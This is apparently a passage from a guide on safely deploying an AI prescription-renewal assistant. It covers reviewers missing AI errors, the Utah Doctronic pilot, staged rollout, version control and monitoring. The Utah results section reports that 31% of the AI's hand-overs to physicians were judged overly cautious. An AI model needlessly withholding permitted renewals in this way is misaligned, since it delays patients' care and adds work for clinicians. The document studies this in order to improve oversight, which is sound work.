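The experiment most similar to a renewal queue is by Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), and is summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors each handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

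Doctors sending drafts unedited explains only some of the missed errors. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, which is seven to nine doctors out of 20. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix the errors, so several must have edited a reply and left the mistake in it.

Suppose 1% of the renewal assistant's 5,000 monthly drafts are seriously wrong.

| Share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch | Faulty drafts | Caught | Signed with the error |
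|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, an optimistic assumption | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 33%, as in the messaging study | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 33%, after the network halves the errors in the drafts | 25 | 8 | 17 |

In this example, halving the errors in the drafts protects more patients than nearly doubling the catch rate. It may also be easier, since engineers can test a change to the assistant on thousands of old requests.

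The 33% is a rough estimate based on 20 doctors and four errors in one region. Prescribers reviewing real renewals could catch more errors than this, because they may know the patient. They could also catch fewer, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and people probably check more carefully when they keep finding mistakes.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested classifications that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%.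 These percentages don't carry over to practice, because a hospital would soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, wrong suggestions misled many radiologists who could classify most mammograms correctly.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, found little sign that physicians in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments. Researchers trained a program to tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. These physicians were seeing the patients themselves, unlike a prescriber who works through a queue of drafts. The test also looked for a general change in the notes, so it could have missed an occasional copied error.

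### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to review clinicians' work rather than having clinicians review the AI's. Its clinicians, mostly clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship, see the patient and enter their findings and plans. A program called AI Consult checks the entries in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problems, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

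As a result, when the AI misses something at Penda, the patient still gets the care the clinician planned. In the renewal queue, the omission goes into the prescription unless Dr Lund notices it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits and compared clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of the records without knowing which group each came from. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

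Penda had to work to achieve these gains. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues whose alerts Penda had hidden. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Clinicians in the AI group also spent longer with each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

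A later randomised trial at Penda measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least within two weeks and in clinics that already audit their care. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened the tool's effect.

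An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in 28.4%. The clinicians in Nairobi often set aside good advice, unlike the doctors in the messaging study, who accepted too many bad drafts.

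*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether health workers could tell good AI advice from bad. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan, read an AI's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without knowing which was which. The AI's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of all suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Yet in 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them provide better care.

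The same study also raises doubt about judging AI assistance from records alone. Academic physicians who read the records of 59 selected patients found errors in a smaller share of the AI-assisted plans, a difference of 16 percentage points, but the physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement. Korom's raters also worked only from records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the reported gain may be better note-keeping. An auditor who judges renewals from the assistant's tidy summaries could be misled in the same way.

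### What separates useful review from a signature

Time is the easiest condition to check. Reviewing 5,000 outputs a month takes about 26 hours at 19 seconds each, but 167 hours at two minutes each, which is roughly one full-time clinician. If the business case for the assistant allowed for only 26 hours, it doesn't cover the staff time needed for careful review.

Drafts don't always save much time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that a study at NYU found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which the work of reviewing drafts may cancel out. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Unneeded drafts also add work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider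 Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software had produced one for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. The renewal network should switch off drafting wherever prescribers usually write their replies from scratch.

A reviewer also needs information that did not come through the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably prevent this and can increase trust in wrong answers. The patient's own words about the "water tablet" would have helped Dr Lund more than another paragraph from the assistant. They should be visible beside the summary without an extra click.

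People find it particularly hard to stay alert for rare errors. If 100 prescribers share the 5,000 drafts equally, each receives a draft with a serious error about once every two months. At the catch rate in the messaging study, a prescriber would notice one every six months, after signing some 300 drafts. In between, she finds nothing seriously wrong, so checking seems a waste of time. The experiments on messages and mammograms used error rates of 22% and 30%, so they provide little evidence of how well people catch errors at a rate of 1%.

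Reviewers must also be able to disagree easily. In Nigeria, health workers reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, but in a survey at the end, 56% agreed that the AI's advice contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that requiring a written explanation may have discouraged reports. If Dr Lund can sign a draft with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the network is encouraging her to sign.

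Penda's comparisons between colleagues create a subtler pressure, because a clinician who wants a better ranking has a reason to follow every alert. The comparisons helped when the alerts were right, but the expert panel in the later trial judged about 4% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Having the human decide before seeing the AI's answer seems sensible, but it does not guarantee good judgement. The Nigerian health workers wrote their own plans first and still could not pick out the good suggestions. Deciding first does leave a record of the prescriber's own judgement, so the network can check whether the drafts improve or worsen her decisions. It also loses most of the time the drafts save, so the network might keep it for renewals that involve a real choice, such as when a patient's kidney function is falling.

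### Design choices and their costs

Clinical Trials Finder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial, designed by researchers in Lahore, that tells physicians how accurate the AI usually is and colour-codes its confidence in each case. Highlighting uncertain passages risks making unmarked text look safe, and the assistant may have been entirely confident when it wrote that no other doctor had changed anything.

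A safer version uses ordinary software to mark words in the patient's reply, such as "doctor", "hospital" and "tablet". That would have drawn attention to the new drug. But it would also mark hundreds of harmless sentences, and prescribers would learn to ignore the marks if the word list grew too long.

**Required checks on high-risk fields.** The screen could ask Dr Lund whether the patient mentions a new medicine and show the full reply beside the question. Answering takes more thought than ticking a box labelled "reviewed". Penda's first month suggests that forcing people to acknowledge a warning does not make them act on it. If each answer takes 15 seconds, one question adds 21 hours of work a month, so the network should ask only about things that software cannot check. It need not ask about dose changes, for example, because the checking program already compares the old dose with the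 new one.

**Planted test cases.** The network can add drafts with known errors to the queue and count how many the prescribers catch. It could work like this:

1. A pharmacist and a clinician write renewals for invented patients. Each contains one realistic mistake, such as a missed drug interaction.
2. The checking program marks them in a field that prescribers cannot see and blocks them from reaching any pharmacy.
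3. A prescriber reviews the draft along with her real ones.
4. The screen then tells her that it was a test and shows her the error.

Reviewing 50 planted drafts a month, at two minutes each, would take the prescribers less than two hours in total. After two months the network would have 100 results. If prescribers had caught 60 of the errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. Each prescriber would have seen only one planted draft, far too few to judge anyone individually.

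Fifty tests would also double the number of serious errors in the queue. That would probably make prescribers more alert, which is good for patients but makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be without the tests. Prescribers who know their patients well may spot an invented name. Altering a real patient's draft would be more convincing, but if the block failed, that patient could receive the wrong drug, so the less convincing test is better. The network should tell staff about the tests beforehand, since people who feel tricked may stop reporting real problems.

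A controlled experiment before launch could better isolate the effect of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, offers a design to copy. It compared physicians given faulty AI advice with physicians given error-free advice. All of them had trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult it. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, graders did not know which group a physician belonged to.

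**Second review of a sample.** If a second clinician rechecks a random 5% of signed drafts, she reads 250 a month. If 20 serious errors get past the first reviewers in a month, her sample will contain one of them on average, and in about 36% of months it will contain none (0.95^20). Random sampling can therefore measure how well the process works over time, but it can't be relied on to catch individual errors. The network could catch more by sampling risky cases more heavily, such as patients who see several specialists, but it would then need a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

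Having a second person check every draft would reduce the errors that get through from 33 to 22, if each reviewer caught 33% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated. But if both read the same summary, they would tend to miss the same errors, and the network would have doubled its review costs for little benefit.

**Caps on volume.** A limit of 20 drafts per prescriber per day would prevent long sessions of hurried signing. With 22 working days in a month, the network would need at least 12 prescribers reviewing every working day. With fewer, the queue would grow and patients would run out of tablets while their drafts wait. The network should therefore decide in advance which requests to review first when a backlog forms.

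### What a low edit rate means

If prescribers change only 2% of the assistant's drafts, that could mean the drafts are good, but it could equally mean that nobody is reading them. The vendor will probably present the low rate as proof of quality.

| | Good drafts, careful review | Poor drafts, inattentive review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that need a correction | 100 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 |
| Share of those that prescribers correct | All | One in five |
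| Edit rate | 2% | 2% |
| Drafts signed with a mistake | 0 | 400 |

The two situations differ in the drafts that nobody edited. To tell them apart, the network can pick 100 of these drafts at random and ask a clinician to decide each renewal from the original chart and the patient's reply, without seeing the draft. She would find no mistakes in the first situation and about eight in the second. At five minutes each, the 100 reviews would take a little over eight hours. This check works because the mistakes are common. A sample of 100 would often contain no serious errors of the kind that occur once in a hundred drafts, so the network needs planted cases for those.

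Review times and records of which documents a prescriber opened cannot establish whether the review was careful, since a prescriber may sign quickly without being careless, or open the laboratory results without taking them in.

A high edit rate doesn't prove careful review either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots almost always had to edit AI drafts before sending them. Researchers often measured how much of the text had changed, so softening a greeting can count for more than correcting 20 mg to 10 mg. The doctors in the messaging study who rewrote a reply but left the error in it would have looked like attentive reviewers. The network should count changes to the drug, dose, quantity or decision separately from changes to wording.

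## Releasing the system in stages and controlling later changes

The network can measure how well prescribers catch the assistant's errors only once they receive its drafts, and an error they miss in a real draft could harm a patient. To limit this risk, the network can release the assistant in stages, each covering more patients than the last, and move to the next stage only when the results justify it.

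### Five stages, each with a way back

The numbers below are starting points for renewals of blood-pressure drugs. A network renewing more dangerous drugs should demand more cases.

| Stage | Entry condition | Evidence gained | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past local cases | The network has set the permission levels, and the log works | Whether the assistant reads this network's records correctly, including rare and dangerous cases | Any serious error: fix it and rerun the whole test |
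| 2. Silent trial | No serious errors on the past cases | Whether live data arrive complete and on time, and how often the assistant and prescribers disagree | A serious error or missing data: return to past cases |
| 3. Every case reviewed | Staff have explained the disagreements, reviewers have enough time, and someone has rehearsed switching the assistant off | How patients answer its questions and what prescribers do with its drafts | A serious error reaches a patient, or reviewers fall behind: return to the silent trial |
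| 4. Sampled review | 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious error | Whether quality lasts once people pay less attention | A serious error in the sample: review every case again |
| 5. Wider use | Three steady months, and trained staff in the new clinics | Whether the results hold for other patients, drugs and staff | One clinic or patient group does worse: return that group to full review |

A prescriber signs every draft at every stage. "Review" in the table means a second check, in which a pharmacist decides the case from the original chart without seeing the draft. Sampled review is much riskier in a system that issues prescriptions itself, because most prescriptions reach the pharmacy before any clinician has looked at them.

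The 3,000 checks in Stage 3 take 250 hours at five minutes each. The original pilot clinic would need 30 months to receive that many requests, so the network should choose a few clinics that together receive about 1,000 a month.

Testing the assistant on past cases is easy, but the charts may reveal the original decisions. If a chart contains a later note saying "lisinopril renewed", the assistant may copy that decision. Charts also change, and the investigator found that staff had added spironolactone after the renewal and entered an earlier start date. The testers therefore have to rebuild each chart as it stood when the patient made the request.

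The network should write down the triggers before launch, because by stage 4 several clinics will have reorganised their work around the assistant, and their managers will have good reasons to call the first serious error a one-off.

### What a silent trial can reveal

In a silent trial, the assistant works on live requests while staff handle the same requests as usual, without seeing its output. This exposes timing problems that tests on past cases miss. Suppose laboratory results reach the EHR immediately but take six hours to reach the assistant. A test on last year's cases would not reveal the delay, because every result has already arrived. In the silent trial, the assistant would keep reporting that a potassium test is missing when the result is already in the EHR.

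The silent trial also gives the fairest comparison with prescribers, because the assistant's draft can't influence their decisions. If the assistant and the prescribers disagree on 200 of 2,000 requests, a clinician can judge those 200 without knowing which decision came from the assistant. She should also read a sample of the requests on which they agreed, since both could have overlooked the same blood test.

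A silent trial can't fully test the renewal assistant, because the assistant asks patients questions. The network could let it read the answers that staff collect under the existing process, but its own questioning would then go untested until stage 3. The silent trials in El Arab and colleagues' sample offer little help with this, because most involved radiology software, which rarely has to question patients.

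Sometimes the hidden output will be right when the staff are wrong. If the assistant flags a potassium level of 6.1 that nobody has acted on, staying quiet to protect the trial would be indefensible. A clinician outside the care team should read the most serious disagreements every day and telephone the prescriber when a patient is in danger, even though each call makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

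Silent running is also useful after launch. By hiding its AI's alerts from a comparison group of clinicians, Penda Health could see that its early problem was how the other clinicians used them, which a silent trial alone could not have shown.

### How Utah set up its renewal pilot

Utah is releasing AI medication renewals to real patients in stages through a pilot with Doctronic. The state and the company signed the *Doctronic Final Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) in October 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot began in December and the company charged $4 per renewal.

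Schedule B of the agreement describes what happens to a request:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard, which also stops one person from collecting refills through several accounts.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
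4. The AI asks about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or hands the case to a physician.

The AI must hand over cases that fall outside guidelines, contain conflicting information or raise a safety concern. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. If the AI cannot verify a patient's identity or bottle, the patient receives only an email address for technical support.

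The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approved list has about 190 drugs, including lisinopril. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | What physicians review |
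|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of the cases handed to physicians |

Schedule B has no silent stage. Doctronic's main earlier evidence was its own comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent care visits, where treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different task because the clinician is usually choosing a treatment for a new complaint.

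The schedule also lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It has no rule for returning to an earlier phase, although the state can end the agreement at any time. Utah's newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, have both pass marks and a rule for going back. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that those systems need at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that must halt the AI. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing every case.

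The state has since tightened Doctronic's first phase. Each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the state's approval before it can advance. Counting each group separately matters because 250 renewals made up mostly of cholesterol tablets would provide very little evidence about how the system handles blood thinners.

Even a single drug class can be too broad a group. The original list put lisinopril and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, in the same cardiovascular class. If flecainide made up 1% of that class's requests, physicians would see only two or three flecainide renewals among the first 250.

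### The missing health record

Doctronic can work without the patient's full health record. The *Policy Memorandum* explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient received, while an EHR may also record kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. Missing this information matters most in long-term treatment, the kind the pilot handles.

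The Office considered requiring either the record or a free telehealth visit before the AI could renew any prescription. It decided against this because many patients could not provide the record and might refuse the visit. The memorandum includes an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two options and document why any of them decline.

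It argued that mandatory records would improve safety only modestly, since the drug list had already excluded the renewals most sensitive to recent test results. But elsewhere the memorandum calls for recent blood tests before patients continue chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and for current laboratory values before Doctronic releases certain blood thinners. All of these drugs were on the list, so the list does not remove the need for test results. The case for access is still reasonable.

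The Surescripts check has one advantage over the invented network's assistant. The patient who wrote about a "water tablet" had been taking spironolactone for eleven days, but her chart did not list it. A dispensing record might have shown the drug if a pharmacy had dispensed and reported it. Charts and dispensing records have different gaps, so the network should check both.

Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber when it renews a patient's drug, though it sends the data to Surescripts. A doctor who relies on patients to book an appointment when their tablets run out may therefore not see them for a long time.

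### The early results

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

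The AI handed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered 69% of those hand-overs appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| What the AI did | What physicians decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second approved | 43 |
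| Recommended renewal | Neither approved | 22 |
| Handed over the case | The hand-over was appropriate | 193 |
| Handed over the case | The hand-over was overly cautious | 87 |

The AI did more than approve every renewal. The first physician agreed with it in about 848 of the 1,000 cases. A program that renewed every prescription would have matched the physicians in about 742, assuming that "overly cautious" means the physicians would have renewed.

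The 97% figure overstates the agreement, however. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If both physicians had reviewed every recommendation, and only those they both agreed with had counted, the rate could not have exceeded 91%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so their employer had an interest in the result. Their judgements may still be right. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

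Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases. The uncertainty in the rate depends on that number. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, including three that neither physician approved, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8.5%. With 30 out of 1,000, the upper limit would be about 4.3%. Hospitals that publish percentages like these should publish the counts too.

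Early safety reports were reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

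### What 250 clean cases prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals thoroughly and find no serious errors. The upper limit on the serious error rate, at 95% confidence, is then about 1.2%, because at that rate the chance of finding none in 250 renewals is about 5% (0.988^250). At that rate, the renewal network would have about 60 serious errors a month.

| True rate of serious errors | Errors a month at 5,000 requests | Chance that 250 cases show none |
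|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 60 | 5% |
| 1% | 50 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 78% |

A system that makes ten serious errors a month would therefore pass the test more often than not. If Utah's phases 1 and 2 covered 1,250 patients with one renewal each and no serious error, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 12 errors a month. These figures also assume that reviewers notice every error, but doctors in the experiment on drafted messages did not.

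The number of cases a physician should check before the system prescribes alone depends on how much harm an error could do. Nolla Health, another company in Utah's programme, prescribes eight topical acne medicines. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Even if all 100 are correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%. That could be tolerable if an error usually causes dry, red skin, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner.

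### Why agreement with a doctor is not proof of safety

A reviewer who sees only what the AI has collected will tend to agree with the AI even when it has missed something. Suppose a patient on metformin, a diabetes drug, developed kidney disease last month and doesn't mention it. Dispensing data won't contain the diagnosis. The AI recommends renewal, the reviewing physician agrees, and the agreement rate goes up even though the patient may need a lower dose or a different drug.

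A physician who reads "renewal appropriate" before looking at the case may lean towards that answer, as many radiologists did when they saw a wrong classification beside a mammogram. Agreement between physician and system is therefore stronger evidence in a silent trial, where the physician doesn't see the system's answer.

Doctors also make mistakes. The *Policy Memorandum* notes that covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. An AI that matched their decisions perfectly would repeat their oversights. Agreement with clinicians might be an acceptable standard for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it doesn't show whether either is safe.

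An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally. At 95% agreement, the five cases in every hundred that differ could be disagreements over a 30-day or a 90-day supply, or they could involve patients with internal bleeding. Utah's newer requirement of no missed hard stops helps if the list of hard stops is good.

The pharmacist's checks against the original chart give the renewal network better evidence, especially if the network also finds out what happened to those patients over the next three months. Even with that follow-up, assessing rare harms will take a long time.

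### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still reviewed every renewal. They described the board's role as advisory and said its letter should have come out of a public meeting. They invited the board to examine the results as they arrived and comment on future proposals.

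The reply makes a much stronger case for phase 1 than for the later phases. Physician review does offer protection, but reviewers' limited time and information restrict how much. The reply doesn't address what should happen when that review shrinks. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supported the board's request, warned that human review in such pilots becomes occasional. The American College of Physicians was concerned about any AI that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

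In response to the board, the state set up a joint working group with it and removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache medicines, from the approved list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot started, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. The renewal network could have the same argument with its own pharmacists and physicians, and it would be easier to resolve before launch.

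The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the dispute, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In late October 2026, the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gave the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and said any continuation would need a decision. It did not announce an extension, any results from the independent review, or the move of any medication group to phase 2. HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme. It is unclear from these accounts whether the pilot was still running in December.

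Utah has extended the approach to three more pilots, announced on 5 October, which all start with clinicians reviewing the AI's work (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

### When the system changes during the test

After the early results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would be a sensible response to the 87 overly cautious hand-overs in every 1,000 requests, but it could also turn some of the 193 justified hand-overs into approvals.

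Changing the AI partway through a phase would also weaken the evidence already collected. If Doctronic changed it after 200 reviewed prescriptions, only the next 50 would come from the version that moved on to phase 2. Fifty cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 6%. Schedule B includes a promise of continuous optimisation but no rule for restarting the count after a change. A hospital needs such a rule because evidence about one version applies to the next only if someone has checked that the two behave alike.

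The invented network faces the same problem after the complaint about the "water tablet". A developer adds a prompt instruction to treat any mention of a new tablet as a change by another doctor. The assistant now handles that reply correctly, but it may also start handing over to prescribers every patient who writes "I take my tablet each morning", which could add several hundred cases to their queue.

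### Which changes need which tests

The network can choose the tests by asking what the change might alter.

| Change | Example | Tests before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier offers a newer version | Full test set, silent trial, limited rollout |
| Prompt | The new instruction about tablets | Full test set, limited rollout |
| Data feed | The laboratory reports kidney results in a different unit | Comparison with the source, full test set, short silent trial |
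| EHR build | An upgrade splits the medication list into current and past drugs | Reading, writing and blocking on invented patients, then the full test set and a short silent trial |
| Patient group or drug | A clinic for people with kidney failure joins | New test cases for that group, then every stage from the silent trial onwards |

A new model gets the hardest tests because it can change the answer to any request. New language models greatly improved Shah and colleagues' scribe, but the next one could make it worse. A change to the data can be as dangerous as a new model. For example, if the feed stops delivering results from outside laboratories, the assistant may treat a year-old kidney test as the latest one.

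If nobody can say what a change might affect, the network should treat the change as it would a new model. Even for the smallest change, the network should test the checking program with forbidden requests, as usual.

Releasing in stages can slow down small improvements, so developers will be tempted to combine ten changes into one release. That saves testing time but makes it hard to find which change caused a new fault. It's better to automate the test set, so that a small prompt change takes an afternoon instead of a month.

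If an urgent security fix can't wait even that long, the network can install it before the tests are complete. Until they are, the network can limit the assistant to collecting test results while clinicians write the renewals.

### From a pinned version to a rollback

The network pins the model, which means it tells the supplier's service to use one exact version rather than the newest. It then treats the model, prompt, rule set and data connections as one numbered release. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so testing the parts separately is not enough. Pinning only delays a change of model, because suppliers withdraw old versions. The network should find out the withdrawal date in advance and start testing the replacement months before it.

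The network might build a fixed local test set from 400 past requests with agreed answers: 200 ordinary, 100 with vague or contradictory wording, 50 forbidden and 50 that went wrong before. The "water tablet" reply belongs in the last group. Software can check the drug, dose, quantity and decision, while a clinician reads the summaries that differ from the previous release. The network should run each case several times because the model can give different answers to the same request.

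A higher total score can hide a serious new error. If the old release gets 380 of the 400 cases right and the new one gets 384, the new release may have corrected ten cases and broken six that used to work. If all six are unnecessary hand-overs, the network could accept them. If the assistant now ignores a swollen lip in one of them, the network should not release the new version, whatever the total.

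Developers who see the same 400 cases every week will gradually fit the prompt to them. The network should hide about a quarter of the cases from the developers and add new cases as patients and practice change. It should also keep the old cases so it can still compare releases.

**Limited rollout.** The new release first handles 5% of requests, or 250 a month, and a pharmacist checks every draft. If 1% of drafts contained a serious error, the network would expect two or three that month, instead of 50 if the release handled every request, with about a 92% chance of at least one. The network should assign each patient, rather than each request, to a release so that nobody gets the old version for one drug and the new version for another.

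**Rollback.** The network keeps the previous release ready and can switch back to it within minutes. Switching back doesn't undo what the faulty release has already done, so staff also have to:

1. stop prescribers from signing drafts that the faulty release left in the queue;
2. use the release number in the log to find prescriptions that prescribers have already signed;
3. contact patients and pharmacies, starting with the most dangerous drugs.

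If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, or an EHR upgrade has made the old release unusable, the network cannot roll back and clinicians have to renew prescriptions by hand. The network should check whether rollback still works by trying it on a test system before each major change.

### Predetermined change control plans

Makers of medical devices face a related problem. In the United States, a company that wants to make a significant change to an authorised device normally has to go back to the FDA first. For software that its maker improves several times a year, this could mean a new application each time. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency clear authority to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. A plan for AI software has three parts:

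- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on more patients or supporting another camera;
- a protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the pass marks and the way users will learn of it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests control those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need a new application. For example, a maker of software that screens for diabetic eye disease might use a plan to add a second camera after a study with a fixed sensitivity target, but could not use it to start diagnosing glaucoma.

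A hospital should ask whether a device has such a plan and which changes it allows. The FDA's approval covers the maker's method of testing and does not show that the new version works with this hospital's cameras or patients, so the hospital still has to run the new version on its own test set. Software outside the definition of a device, which may include some renewal assistants, has no FDA plan, but the network can use the same format for it. The network can agree in advance which prompt changes developers may release after a passed test, and hold approval meetings only for changes of model or patient group.

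### When the vendor changes the model without notice

Pinning a version depends on the vendor, and some vendors update their products whenever they like. The network can ask for notice of updates in the contract, but it also needs its own way to detect them.

Many model suppliers return a version name with each answer. If the vendor passes that name on, the network can log it and raise an alert when it changes. The name may stay the same when the vendor edits the prompt, so the network should also send the live assistant thirty requests from invented patients every night and compare the drafts with earlier ones. If an update changes the decision in 10% of requests, the chance that it affects none of the thirty is about 4% (0.9^30). If it changes only 1%, that chance is about 74%, and repeating the same thirty requests the next night does little to lower it. The network has to find rarer faults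 through its routine monitoring.

Suppose Tuesday night's drafts leave out potassium results. The system owner should treat this as an unapproved release and stop new drafts. Staff then run the full test set and ask the vendor what changed. The network's log will still show the old release number, so it can't be used to identify the affected patients. Monday night's results were normal, so the search can be limited to the roughly 167 requests since then, which a pharmacist can recheck in about 14 hours.

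The hospital may be unable to pin AI features built into the EHR to an exact version or restore an earlier release. It can still test each feature on invented patients every night and switch it off if the answers change. It should therefore use these features only for tasks that staff could take over again the next morning.

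## Monitoring performance and harm in daily use

The nightly invented requests can reveal a vendor's unannounced update, but not whether real patients are getting the right renewals. They can also miss drift, a change in patients, data, practice or the model that alters performance after release. For example, the assistant may do worse as the network takes on sicker patients, even though its answers to the invented requests stay the same.

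### Five things to watch

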